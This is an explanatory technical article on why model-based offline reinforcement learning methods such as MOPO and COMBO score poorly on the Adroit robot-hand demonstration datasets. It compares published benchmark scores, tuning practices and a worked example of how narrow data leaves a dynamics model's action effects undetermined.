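# Why model-based offline reinforcement learning tends to fail on narrow, high-dimensional demonstration data

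## Offline reinforcement learning, learned models and demonstration data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a numerical reward. Usually it learns by trial and error, adjusting its actions according to the rewards it receives. In offline reinforcement learning, the program must instead learn to act well using only a fixed set of recorded experience from a person, a hand-written controller or an earlier program. This approach is attractive where experiments are expensive or dangerous, as in much of robotics, driving and medicine.

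Model-based offline methods train a simulator on recorded data, then train a policy on experience that the simulator generates. They have done well on simulated walking robots, but several have scored near zero on demonstration data for a simulated robot hand, including on datasets where simply copying the demonstrations works well. Researchers have proposed several causes, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the parts of these methods fit together.

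### States, actions and values

At each time step, the program receives a description of the situation, the state $s$, and outputs an action $a$. For a robot hand, the state might contain the joint angles and an object's position, and the action might be a target angle for each joint. The environment then returns a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. The record of one step, $(s, a, r, s')$, is called a transition, and an offline dataset is a collection of transitions. The behaviour policy is whatever chose the recorded actions.

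A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away keeps a little over a third of its value.

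Most of the methods at issue are actor-critic methods, which train two neural networks side by side. The actor is the policy. The critic, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the actor from then on. For each transition, training moves the critic's estimate towards a target made of the recorded reward and the critic's own estimate one step later:

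$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

This is the Bellman update, and using one estimate as the target for another is called bootstrapping. Between these updates, training shifts the actor towards actions with higher critic values.

With a fixed dataset, the problem comes from the right-hand side of that update. The pair $(s,a)$ on the left and the next state $s'$ on the right are both recorded, but the actor chooses the action in $s'$, and the dataset may hold no example of that action there. The critic's value is then an extrapolation that no update has checked. Suppose the one recorded action in $s'$ is worth 50 and ten unrecorded actions are each worth 40. If the critic's estimates for those ten range from 20 to 60, the actor moves towards the action estimated at 60. Every update that leads into $s'$ then uses 60 as the value of $s'$, and the error spreads to earlier states.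 A program with access to the environment would try the action, receive 40 and lower its estimate, but offline training has no such correction. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the actor's search for the highest value turns ordinary estimation error into overestimation, and that the values often grow without limit while the policy's real performance collapses.

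Model-free methods train on the recorded transitions without building a simulator, and they limit overestimation by staying near the recorded actions. Some, such as batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), constrain the actor, which picks among candidate actions from a generative model of the behaviour policy and makes only small adjustments to them. Others, such as conservative Q-learning (CQL), change the critic by adding a training term that lowers the values of unrecorded actions. Behaviour cloning goes furthest, using supervised learning to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. It uses no reward and no critic, so it has no value estimates to inflate.

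The drawback is that the policy can't go far beyond the recorded data. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) gives two reasons for going further. The recorded behaviour is usually suboptimal, and the task at hand may differ from the one the behaviour policy was performing.

### Practising in a learned simulator

A dynamics model is a network that predicts the next state, and usually the reward, from the current state and action. Most offline methods that train a policy with such a model descend from model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, designed for ordinary online learning. The common offline version, for which Sims and colleagues give pseudocode, runs like this:

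1. Train several dynamics models on the dataset. Model $i$ outputs a Gaussian distribution, $\hat{p}_i(s', r \mid s, a) = \mathcal{N}(\mu_i(s,a), \Sigma_i(s,a))$, where $\mu_i$ is the prediction and the diagonal covariance $\Sigma_i$ is the spread around it. Training maximises the likelihood of the recorded transitions. Together the models form an ensemble, and in MBPO each member trains on its own random resample of the data.
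2. Draw a starting state at random from the dataset.
3. Let the current actor choose an action, pick one member of the ensemble at random, and sample a next state and reward from its Gaussian. Feed the predicted state back in and repeat for $k$ steps. The result is a synthetic rollout, and $k$ is its horizon.
4. Put the synthetic transitions in a buffer, and draw training batches that mix them with recorded transitions in a fixed ratio.
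5. Update critic and actor on those batches, usually with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for online learning.
6. Return to step 2 with the updated actor, so that new synthetic data follows the actor as it changes.

In online reinforcement learning, the actor also acts in the real environment, and the dynamics model trains again on the resulting data. An actor that has found a flaw in the model therefore soon produces the data that corrects it. Offline, the model trains only on the fixed dataset. Yu and colleagues warned that an actor may then exploit regions where the model is wrong, with no later data to correct the mistake.

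Many earlier methods started every rollout at the beginning of the task, so the rollouts had to be as long as the task and prediction errors compounded over them. Starting from states in the middle of recorded trajectories covers the late stages of a task with rollouts of only a few steps. Janner and colleagues proved a lower bound on the real return of a policy trained this way. Taken literally, the bound is best at a rollout length of $k = 0$, where the model is not used at all. They justified using the model with an experiment, in which they trained models on data from one policy and tested them on policies that moved gradually away from it. The error rose with the distance, but more slowly for models trained on more data. The case for synthetic rollouts therefore depended on the model generalising to new policies, which in turn depended on the amount of data.

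Even so, there were good reasons to expect the procedure to suit the offline setting. Synthetic rollouts give the offline critic predicted outcomes for actions that are missing from the dataset. If the actor drifts towards an overrated action, the rollout includes that action, the model predicts what follows, and the critic trains on the prediction. Yu and colleagues also argued that, because a dynamics model is trained by supervised learning, it learns from every transition even where rewards are rare, and its training is more stable than bootstrapping. They added that methods for estimating the uncertainty of supervised networks were already well developed. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) similarly says that, in online learning, rollouts multiply the available transitions and move the training data towards the states that the current policy would visit.

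In early experiments, Yu and colleagues ran unmodified MBPO and SAC on two offline tasks, one from a standard benchmark and one that required behaviour outside the data. MBPO did far better on both. SAC is a weak baseline because it has no protection against overestimating the value of actions, but the same group also found that unmodified MBPO did surprisingly well against model-free methods designed for offline use. Their method, MOPO, kept the MBPO loop and subtracted a penalty from the synthetic reward where the model seemed unreliable. Around the same time, MOReL ended rollouts when the ensemble disagreed too much, and COMBO combined the MOPO procedure with a conservative critic. Because the three methods have so much in common, *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts them into one framework in which their components can be recombined. Short horizons with some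 form of pessimism remain the usual approach, and *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) argues against that convention.

### The D4RL benchmark and the Adroit hand

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets released because earlier tests had become too easy. Those tests used logs from the training runs of online algorithms, on which simple baselines did about as well as new offline methods. D4RL added data from human demonstrations, hand-written controllers, and behaviour that was not aimed at the task. Each task pairs a dataset for training with a simulator in which researchers test the finished policy. The collection is still in use, and *Minari* (2026), which describes a public library of reinforcement learning datasets, lists 31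 from D4RL.

Because raw returns differ enormously between tasks, D4RL rescales them:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}$$

A policy that picks actions uniformly at random scores 0 and a reference expert scores 100, though scores can fall outside that range. For the walking robots, the expert is an SAC agent. For the robot hand, it is a policy that Fu and colleagues describe as cloned from human demonstrations and then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. A score of 50 therefore means different things on walking and hand tasks.

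The robot-hand tasks are called Adroit, after the hand. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) introduced them to show that a few demonstrations could speed up online learning. The hand has 24 joints to control, and in some tasks the policy also moves the arm. The table combines the dataset sizes from Fu and colleagues with the dimensions from the *Adroit Pen*, *Adroit Door*, *Adroit Hammer* and *Adroit Relocate* pages of the documentation by the Farama Foundation, which maintains the current versions of the tasks.

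| Task | What the hand must do | Action dimensions | State dimensions | Human transitions | Cloned transitions | Expert transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | Turn a pen to a target orientation | 24 | 45 | 5,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Door | Undo a latch and swing the door open | 28 | 39 | 6,729 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Hammer | Pick up a hammer and drive in a nail | 26 | 46 | 11,310 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
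| Relocate | Pick up a ball and carry it to a target | 30 | 39 | 9,942 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The human sets hold 25 demonstrations per task. Rajeswaran and colleagues recorded them in virtual reality, tracking the fingers with a glove and the base of the hand with a separate tracker, and kept successful attempts. They added random noise of up to 0.1 radians to the joint commands so that the data would show some recovery from small deviations. The pen set is also labeled "human", but its demonstrations came from a policy that the group had trained with reinforcement learning, because people found the pen hard to handle in virtual reality without a sense of touch.

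The expert sets come from a policy fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. For the cloned sets, Fu and colleagues trained an imitation policy on the demonstrations, ran it, and mixed its data half and half with the demonstrations. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cloned* page for the door task, those demonstrations came from both expert and human sources. Cloned data includes many failed attempts, because imitation policies were usually unsuccessful on these tasks in the experiments of Rajeswaran and colleagues. Their cloned hammer policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail.

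Rewards on Adroit consist mostly of bonuses for being at or near success. The relocate task gives 10 per step when the ball is within 10 centimetres of the target and 20 when it is within 5. The pen task gives 10 and then 50 as the pen's orientation approaches the target, and the hammer task gives 25 and then 75 as the nail goes in. The supplementary notes by Rajeswaran and colleagues list bonuses for the door task of 8, 2 and 10 as the hinge passes 1.0, 1.2 and 1.35 radians. Small terms for distance and alignment are added to the bonuses, so D4RL's classification of the domain as sparse-reward is slightly too strong. The Farama Foundation's *Human* page for the pen data gives the reward type as "dense".

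Given these bonuses, a policy that scores 0 or 1 on hammer has in practice not driven the nail in. The raw and normalised results reported by Fu and colleagues imply that one normalised point equals a return of about 130. A policy earns more than that in a couple of time steps with the nail driven in, and an episode lasts up to 200 steps.

These tasks are hard to predict for reasons beyond the number of dimensions. Fingers constantly make and break contact with the object, and a tiny difference in a joint angle can decide whether a grip holds or slips. Rajeswaran and colleagues chose model-free learning partly because a good model of contact-rich manipulation is difficult to specify or learn. The recorded state is also incomplete. In the pen task, it includes the finger angles and the pen's velocity but not the fingers' velocities, so two situations with identical recorded states and actions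 can lead to different next states.

The D4RL locomotion datasets, by contrast, cover three simulated bodies, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with 3, 6 and 6 action dimensions and a reward at every step for moving forward. The "random" and "medium" sets hold 1 million transitions each, the "medium-replay" sets between about 100,000 and 200,000, and the "medium-expert" sets 2 million. The medium-expert sets are thus 400 times the size of the pen demonstration set, although their bodies have at most a quarter as many action dimensions.

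Scarce data alone doesn't explain why the hand tasks are hard for a learned model. The Adroit expert and cloned sets are about as large as most locomotion sets, and model-based methods have done badly on them too. Narrowness, meaning that the data covers few states and few alternative actions in each, doesn't cleanly separate Adroit from locomotion either, since Fu and colleagues list narrow data distributions as a property of both. Adroit combines narrow data, many dimensions and frequent contact, and any of these could be causing the poor results.

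### The two-part explanation

*Double Check Your State Before Trusting It* (Lyu, Li and Lu, 2022) contains the most direct published account of the failure, in a single sentence. The paper proposes a way of enlarging offline datasets with synthetic transitions and compares it with eight other methods on the twelve Adroit datasets. The two model-based methods among the eight, MOPO and COMBO, scored close to zero on most of the datasets. Lyu, Li and Lu gave two reasons. The data is narrow and high-dimensional, so a forward dynamics model trained on it has trouble producing accurate transitions. The actor also chooses the actions in the synthetic rollouts while it is still learning, so "the error may accumulate" if an update sends the actor in a wrong direction.

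The first reason places the cause of failure in step 1 of the procedure above, and the second places it in step 3 together with the return to step 2. A bad update makes the actor propose actions further from the data, where the model's predictions are worse. The critic trains on those predictions, and the actor's next update relies on that critic.

Lyu and colleagues designed their method to address both reasons. A generative model of the recorded behaviour, rather than the actor, chooses the synthetic actions. A second dynamics model, which runs backwards in time, checks each prediction of the forward model, and only the 20% of transitions on which the two models agree best go into the training data. A model-free learner, BCQ in the Adroit experiments, then trains on the enlarged dataset. This method did much better than MOPO and COMBO, but it differs from them in the choice of actions,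 the filtering and the learner, so the comparison can't show how much each reason contributes to the failure.

The two reasons also lead to different predictions about replacing the actor in step 3 with an imitation of the demonstrator. If the model is already wrong close to the recorded actions, the replacement should help only a little. If the model is adequate there and goes wrong only where the actor takes it, the replacement should prevent most of the damage. Both reasons assume that the failure starts with inaccurate model predictions, but Sims and colleagues found that on locomotion tasks the standard loop mostly fails even when the true dynamics replace the learned model.

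## How model-based methods score on the robot-hand demonstrations

### MOPO and COMBO against imitation

Lyu and colleagues drew their two-part explanation from a comparison on all twelve Adroit datasets, in the original "v0" release. MOPO's total score across the twelve was 6.4 and COMBO's was 59.1, compared with 440.8 for behaviour cloning and 476.7 for BCQ. Matching the reference expert on every dataset would give a total of 1,200. On eight of the twelve datasets, MOPO scored lower than a policy that picks actions at random.

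The table splits up those totals. It also has a column for SAC, here applied directly to the recorded data without a dynamics model.

| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | BCQ | SAC | MOPO | COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, human | 34.4 | 68.9 | 6.3 | 9.7 | 27.7 |
| Pen, cloned | 56.9 | 44.0 | 23.5 | -2.1 | -2.4 |
| Pen, expert | 85.1 | 114.9 | 6.1 | -0.6 | 11.5 |
| Door, expert | 34.9 | 99.0 | 7.5 | -0.2 | 4.9 |
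| Hammer, expert | 125.6 | 107.2 | 25.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Relocate, expert | 101.3 | 41.6 | -0.3 | -0.2 | 17.2 |
| The other six datasets, summed | 2.6 | 1.1 | 4.4 | -0.5 | -0.1 |
| Total | 440.8 | 476.7 | 72.7 | 6.4 | 59.1 |

Behavior cloning outscores MOPO by 434 points in total. The four expert datasets account for 348 of those points, and the human and cloned pen datasets for another 84. The human and cloned datasets for door, hammer and relocate add only 3 points, because behavior cloning fails on them too. So imitation succeeds where model-based methods fail only on the expert data and the pen datasets.

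SAC has no learned model, yet it totals only 72.7 on Adroit, a little more than either model-based method. It does clearly better than MOPO on pen-cloned and hammer-expert. Adding a model made SAC work on locomotion tasks but didn't help on Adroit. Because SAC also fails on Adroit without a model, we can't conclude from these scores that the model caused the failure.

COMBO allows a more direct comparison because its critic penalizes unrecorded actions in much the same way as CQL's, and CQL uses no model. CQL totals 483.8 on the same datasets, and COMBO scores about an eighth of that. Either the synthetic data cancelled the benefit that the penalty gives CQL, or the particular implementation of COMBO caused the low score.

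Neither MOPO's paper nor COMBO's had reported Adroit scores, so Lyu and colleagues produced them, using five random seeds for each method. They ran MOPO from its official code and wrote their own version of COMBO. They copied the scores for cloning, BCQ, CQL and SAC from the D4RL paper. They describe no tuning of MOPO or COMBO for the hand. For their own method, they searched over five values for the share of real data in each training batch, separately for every dataset, and adjusted the rollout horizon on some datasets. MOPO is sensitive to these kinds of settings, so a score of 6.4 could partly reflect settings that suit walking robots.

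### How much tuning recovers

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) had already tested how much tuning could improve MOPO in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used the v0 pen and hammer datasets, which as far as they knew no model-based offline study had used before. For the standard version, they tried penalty weights of 1 and 5 and horizons of 1 and 5, and kept the best combination. For the tuned version, an automated search chose among six kinds of uncertainty penalty, penalty weights up to 100, horizons up to 50 steps and ensembles of up to 15 models. They ran the search separately for each dataset, and each run took roughly 200 hours on one graphics card.

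| Dataset | MOPO | Tuned version | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, human | 6.2 | 19.0 | 37.5 |
| Pen, cloned | 5.4 | 23.0 | 39.2 |
| Pen, expert | 15.1 | 50.6 | 107.0 |
| Hammer, human | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Hammer, cloned | 0.2 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Hammer, expert | 6.2 | 23.3 | 86.7 |

Over the six datasets, the search raised MOPO's total from 33 to 122. CQL totals 277 without a comparable search, since its scores come from the D4RL paper. Cloning totals 304, according to figures that Lyu and colleagues copied. Bad settings therefore explain part of MOPO's failure, but even after a thorough search it scored less than half as much as either simple baseline. Lu and colleagues were more hopeful. They concluded that model-based methods can learn useful policies on Adroit, and pointed out that 5.2 was the best score so far on hammer-cloned, though it is only about a twentieth of the expert's score.

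The two groups also report different scores for plain MOPO. On pen-expert, Lu and colleagues got 15.1 (standard deviation 9.7) and Lyu and colleagues got -0.6. On hammer-expert, they got 6.2 and 0.3 respectively. The datasets are the same and the algorithm is nominally the same, so the difference must come from settings, implementation or random seeds. Implementation is a plausible cause, because Lu and colleagues found that the published code for MOPO and MOReL departs from the papers in ways that affect the scores. For instance, MOReL's code leaves out the special halting state that its paper describes, and it appears to use a hard-coded reward function where the paper has a learned one. Anyone who rebuilds such a method from its paper, as Lyu and colleagues did with COMBO, may end up with something weaker than the original.

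Lu and colleagues believed that the remaining gap might arise because the dynamics model does not capture Adroit's sparse rewards accurately, but they reported no experiment on this. The explanation is plausible, since the bonuses on these tasks jump when the object crosses a threshold, and a network that predicts an average reward will tend to smooth the jump. An actor could then collect part of a bonus in the model for a state that earns nothing in reality. A natural test would keep the learned state predictions and replace the learned reward with the true reward function. If scores stayed low, errors in the learned reward would not explain the gap.

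### Later methods that do better

Scores on the robot-hand tasks rose between 2023 and 2026. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2024) made the widest comparison in *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration*. Their method, MoMo, keeps the actor near the recorded actions and stops a synthetic rollout once it strays too far from the data. They ran it with and without the dynamics model, using five seeds and one set of settings for all twelve Adroit datasets.

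The scores for the other methods come from those methods' original papers. Two of the methods, MOBILE (2023) and ARMOR, are model-based. MOBILE lowers value targets where the models in its ensemble lead to different value estimates. ARMOR lowers the values of the actor's actions relative to those of a reference policy, which can be a clone of the demonstrator.

| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | MOBILE | ARMOR | MoMo without the model | MoMo with the model |
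|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, human | 34.4 | 30.1 | 72.8 | 67.2 | 74.9 |
| Pen, cloned | 56.9 | 69.0 | 51.4 | 77.2 | 74.1 |
| Door, human | 0.5 | -0.2 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 11.3 |
| Door, cloned | -0.1 | 24.0 | -0.1 | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Hammer, human | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Hammer, cloned | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Average of these six | 15.7 | 20.8 | 22.2 | 25.6 | 28.1 |
| Average of the four expert datasets | 86.7 | no scores | 106.4 | 99.0 | 118.1 |

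The 2022 claim by Lyu and colleagues that model-based methods generally fail on Adroit no longer holds. ARMOR and MoMo both beat the reference expert on average across the expert datasets, while MOPO scored below 1 on each of them. MoMo's total score over all twelve datasets is 641, compared with 441 for behavior cloning.

The synthetic data accounts for only part of MoMo's score. Without the model, MoMo totals 549. The model adds 92 points, 77 of them on the expert datasets. On the cloned datasets it adds 2 points in total, and it lowers the pen-cloned score by 3. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt report no standard deviations for these scores, so differences this small mean little.

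The same is true of the augmentation method of Lyu and colleagues. It raised BCQ's total score from 477 to 607, but 105 of those 130 points come from expert data. Of these, 64 come from relocate-expert, where BCQ scores 41.6 without augmentation and cloning scores 101.3. The augmentation added less to implicit Q-learning (IQL), a stronger model-free method that trains its critic without evaluating unrecorded actions, raising its total from 563 to 604.

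MOBILE scores 24.0 on door-cloned, where no other method in the comparison scores above 5.8. If it had scored zero there, its average over the six datasets would be 16.8, barely above cloning. The score may well be genuine, but it covers only one dataset and comes from a paper that did its own tuning.

The newest model-based result comes from Ni and colleagues, whose method, NEUBAY, has no uncertainty penalty and uses rollouts that can last for hundreds of steps. They tested it on the human and cloned datasets for pen, door and hammer in the "v1" release, and left out relocate because every method scores near zero on it. NEUBAY scored 91.3 on pen-cloned and 14.4 on hammer-cloned, where the best earlier scores in their comparison were 74.1 and 5.0. Its average over the six datasets was 21.1, below MoMo's 28.1.

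NEUBAY's scores vary widely across the datasets behind that average. Ni and colleagues also report that its three non-zero Adroit datasets average 42.2, so those three supply the whole total of about 127 points. Pen-cloned and hammer-cloned account for 106 of them, which leaves about 21 for the third dataset. NEUBAY's score on pen-human therefore can't be more than about 21, compared with 34.4 for behavior cloning by the D4RL figure and 74.9 for MoMo.

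Pen-human and pen-cloned use the same task and the same hand, but pen-cloned is a hundred times larger and more mixed in quality. MOBILE and NEUBAY, which have no term tying the actor to the recorded actions, do far better on pen-cloned than on pen-human. ARMOR and MoMo, which use recorded behaviour as a reference for the actor, do as well or better on pen-human. Four methods are a small sample, and they differ in many other ways, but these results suggest that an actor trained in a learned model without such a reference can control a high-dimensional hand when the data is large and varied, and struggles otherwise. Ni and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They class pen-human among the 15 datasets in their benchmarks with narrow coverage, and NEUBAY is among the best methods on only three of those.

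### Where nearly every method scores near zero

On door, hammer and relocate with human or cloned data, almost no score in the table above exceeds 10, and the same is true of model-free methods. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025), a model-free paper that derives rewards from a learned embedding, reports scores such as 7.7 on door-human, 1.8 on hammer-human and 0.2 on relocate-human. It still treats differences between such low scores as evidence. On door-cloned, it says its method finds useful reward signals where rivals fail, based on a score of 1.7 with a standard deviation of 2.9, against scores near zero.

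More recent baselines are somewhat higher. *Minari* reports new scores for six model-free methods from CORL, a library of reference implementations, on datasets regenerated with current software (labelled "v2"). On human and cloned data, the best of the six reached 13.9 on door, 27.6 on hammer and 1.5 on relocate. The relocate averages imply that four of the six methods score around 100 on the expert data and the other two score about 1, so model-free methods can also fail on a million transitions of expert behaviour.

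Imitation can achieve only low scores here because the demonstrations themselves score low. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) lists the average normalised return of the recorded trajectories in the v1 data. The human demonstrations average 28.4 on door and 23.8 on hammer, and the cloned data averages 12.3 and 8.1. A policy that matched the human demonstrators exactly would therefore score in the twenties, so a score of 10 on door-human is better than it looks.

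A policy that faithfully copied the demonstrations might not even score in the twenties, because the people worked slowly. The v0 datasets have 25 demonstrations per task, averaging about 270 recorded steps on door, 400 on relocate and 450 on hammer, while a test episode on hammer lasts at most 200 steps. A policy that moved at the demonstrator's pace would often run out of time before driving in the nail. This probably explains some of the zeros, and it is unrelated to dynamics models. It also means that NEUBAY's 14.4 on hammer-cloned, though small, is better than the average trajectory in its data.

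Researchers have responded by narrowing their tests. Ni and colleagues and the decision-transformer paper both dropped relocate. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another model-free paper, kept only pen-human and pen-cloned. This sensibly avoids uninformative zeros, but it makes an "Adroit average" depend heavily on which tasks are in it. Pen accounts for 88% of MoMo's total over the six datasets in the table. An average over pen alone would make every method look several times better, and adding the expert datasets would change the ranking.

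### Model-free learners that lose a good policy

If model-free learners can also collapse on this data, they may never find a good policy, or they may find one and then lose it. Pre-training makes it possible to distinguish these two causes. It fits the actor to the recorded actions by behaviour cloning, and the critic to the discounted rewards that followed each recorded step. The actor and critic are then consistent with the data and with each other before bootstrapping begins. On locomotion data, this makes later training much faster.

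On Adroit, two model-free methods, TD3+BC and EDAC, perform at roughly the level of the demonstrations after pre-training, but their performance often collapses within a short period of ordinary reinforcement learning. Each method constrains only the actor or only the critic. TD3+BC adds a behavior-cloning term to the actor's objective but doesn't prevent the critic from overestimating the value of actions that aren't in the data. EDAC lowers the critic's values where an ensemble of critics disagrees, without directly constraining the actor to stay close to the data.

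Restraining both the actor and the critic prevents most of the loss in performance. On pen-human, plain EDAC averages 9.2 over the last part of training, with four seeds. Pre-trained EDAC with a cloning term on the actor averages 71.7, and pre-trained TD3+BC with CQL's penalty on the critic averages 74.1. Both combinations score about as well without pre-training, so most of the benefit comes from the restraints. Plain cloning scores 68.3 in the same experiments, and the standard deviations are around 15, so neither combination clearly improves on cloning.

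EDAC's 9.2 is almost the same as the 9.7 that Lyu and colleagues report for MOPO on pen-human. Both methods use disagreement or estimated uncertainty to discourage bad actions, and neither ties the actor to the demonstrations, but only MOPO learns a dynamics model. The similar scores suggest that a good part of MOPO's failure on small demonstration sets comes from relying on uncertainty without tying the actor to the demonstrations, and only the rest from its dynamics model.

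### Can the scores be compared?

The studies differ in data release, in who ran the baselines and in how much tuning each method had.

| Source | Data release | Seeds | Baselines | Tuning of the source's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | v0 | 5 | MOPO from official code, COMBO rebuilt, most others copied from D4RL | Real-data share per dataset, horizon on some |
| Lu and colleagues | v0 | 4 on locomotion | Own MOPO with four settings, CQL scores as in D4RL | Automated search per dataset |
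| Srinivasan and Knottenbelt | Cloning and CQL scores match v0 | 5 | Copied from the original papers | One group of settings for all Adroit data |
| Ni and colleagues | v1 | 6 on locomotion | MoMo's average matches its own paper | Two settings per dataset |
| *Minari* | v2, regenerated | 3 | CORL library | Best checkpoint of each run |

The human datasets for pen, door and hammer are only 3 to 4% smaller in v1 than in v0, so dataset size can't explain large differences between studies that used the two releases. The contents may differ in other ways.

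The cloning baseline is a bigger problem, because most of these papers repeat D4RL's score of 34.4 on pen-human. Cloning scored 68.3 in the pre-training experiments, with a different training schedule and a network that uses layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden features at each layer. Against that baseline, MOBILE's 30.1 and NEUBAY's 21 or less look considerably worse, and the advantage of ARMOR and MoMo over imitation shrinks from about 40 points to about 5. On pen-cloned, the stronger network scored 53.2 against D4RL's 56.9, so NEUBAY's 91.3 there is still ahead of imitation.

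Most of the tuning used the test simulator. Ni and colleagues say they picked the best settings for each dataset by running the finished policy in the true environment, and that the baselines in their comparison were tuned the same way. Lu and colleagues end by looking forward to ways of judging an agent "without querying the environment", which implies that their own search did query it. A user with a real robot hand and 25 demonstrations couldn't do this without many trials on the hardware, which offline learning is meant to avoid. The published scores are therefore closer to each method's best performance than to what such a user would get.

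This practice tends to favour methods with more settings to adjust. It should help model-based methods in particular, since they have a rollout horizon, a penalty weight and a data ratio to tune in addition to everything a model-free learner has. Even so, the tuned MOPO scored far below CQL on the pen. MoMo's scores are more persuasive because they came from one group of settings, although Srinivasan and Knottenbelt chose different values for Adroit than for locomotion and tested sensitivity to those values only on locomotion data.

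The regenerated baselines in *Minari* have a similar bias from another source. They report the best checkpoint of each run, chosen by testing the policy repeatedly during training, so a high score may partly reflect luck. Two of the six methods there average 34.8 and 33.0 over the same six datasets on which MoMo averages 28.1 and NEUBAY 21.1. Lyu and colleagues and Lu and colleagues averaged the last ten evaluations instead of taking the best checkpoint. Their rule lowers a method's score if its policy collapses late in training. Where such collapses are common, the choice between these two rules could change scores by more than the difference between a model-based method and a model-free one.

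## What a dynamics model cannot learn from narrow data

Lyu and colleagues blamed the Adroit scores partly on the difficulty of training forward models well on narrow, high-dimensional data. Larger networks and longer training can't remove all of that difficulty. If a demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, the recordings hold no information about what any other action would have done there, so models that predict very different results for those actions can fit the recordings equally well.

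### A perfect fit that gets the action wrong

This illustrative example has one state variable, one action variable and no noise. The true dynamics are $s' = 1.0s + 0.5a$, and the task is to bring $s$ to zero. The demonstrator always chooses $a = -0.4s$, so every recorded transition satisfies $s' = 0.8s$. A linear model $\hat{s}' = \alpha s + \beta a$ fits the recordings exactly whenever $\alpha - 0.4\beta = 0.8$, which is true of infinitely many pairs $(\alpha, \beta)$. The table compares three of these pairs with the true dynamics.

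| Model $(\alpha, \beta)$ | Next state if $a = -0.4s$ | Next state if $a = -s$ | Action that should bring $s$ to zero | Where that action really leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (1.0, 0.5) | $0.8s$ | $0.5s$ | $-2s$ | $0$ |
| (0.8, 0) | $0.8s$ | $0.8s$ | none | – |
| (1.2, 1.0) | $0.8s$ | $0.2s$ | $-1.2s$ | $0.4s$ |
| (0.69, -0.28) | $0.8s$ | $0.97s$ | $2.5s$ | $2.25s$ |

All three models have zero error on the demonstrations. Once the policy changes to $a = -s$, their predictions of the next state range from $0.2s$ to $0.97s$, while the true value is $0.5s$.

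The last model has the wrong sign for the action's effect, yet ordinary training favours it. It has the smallest sum of squared weights of all the exact fits. Gradient descent from zero weights converges to it, and weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours small weights too. The sign comes out wrong because the recorded action always has the opposite sign to $s$. A negative weight on the action helps to predict a next state with the same sign as $s$, and the fit with the smallest weights uses both inputs. An actor trained in this model would learn to play $a = 2.5s$, which would make the real state more than double at every step.

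The model (1.2, 1.0) is also wrong, since it doubles the true effect of the action. But a policy optimised in it would reach $0.4s$ in reality, which is better than the demonstrator's $0.8s$. The recordings give no way to tell the model that improves the policy from the one that ruins it.

The same thing happens with any number of variables. Let the state have $n$ dimensions and the action $m$, with true dynamics $s' = As + Ba$ and a demonstrator who plays $a = Ks$. For any $n \times m$ matrix $D$, the model $(A - DK,\; B + D)$ makes the correct prediction on all of the data:

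$$(A - DK)s + (B + D)Ks = (A + BK)s$$

If the policy switches to $a = K's$, the prediction is off by $D(K' - K)s$. This error is zero for the demonstrator's own policy and grows in proportion to $K' - K$. Since $D$ is arbitrary, the data put no limit on the size of the error.

$D$ has $n \times m$ entries, so more action dimensions leave more of the model undetermined. With the benchmark tasks' state and action dimensions, a linear model would have 33 undetermined parameters for Hopper, 102 for HalfCheetah, 1,080 for the pen and 1,196 for the hammer. These counts assume that the demonstrated states span the state space. If they don't, part of $A$ is undetermined as well. A neural network has even more freedom, because it can add any function of state and action that is zero at the demonstrated actions.

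### What noise in the demonstrations restores

People never repeat a movement exactly. Suppose the demonstrator in the example plays $a = -0.4s + e$, where $e$ is random with standard deviation $\sigma$. Similar states now occur with slightly different actions, so a model can learn the action's effect by comparing the next states. From $N$ transitions, least squares recovers the coefficient 0.5 with a standard error of about $\tau / (\sigma\sqrt{N})$, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of everything else that disturbs the next state. Halving $\sigma$ therefore quadruples the data needed for the same precision. A controller with no such variation leaves the coefficient undetermined however long it runs, so the million transitions in an Adroit expert set may not be enough to make a model accurate.

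In a linear system, a little noise in the actions is enough to estimate their effect accurately. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $\tau = 0.05$ and 5,000 transitions, the size of the pen demonstration set, the standard error is 0.007, which rules out the wrong-sign model. The same noise reveals much less on a real or simulated hand, because the effect of a finger command depends on the hand's posture and on what the finger is touching. Small variations show the effect of small changes near the demonstrated action, but little about the effect of a movement several times larger. The noise of up to 0.1 radians that Rajeswaran and colleagues added to the joint commands supplies this local information.

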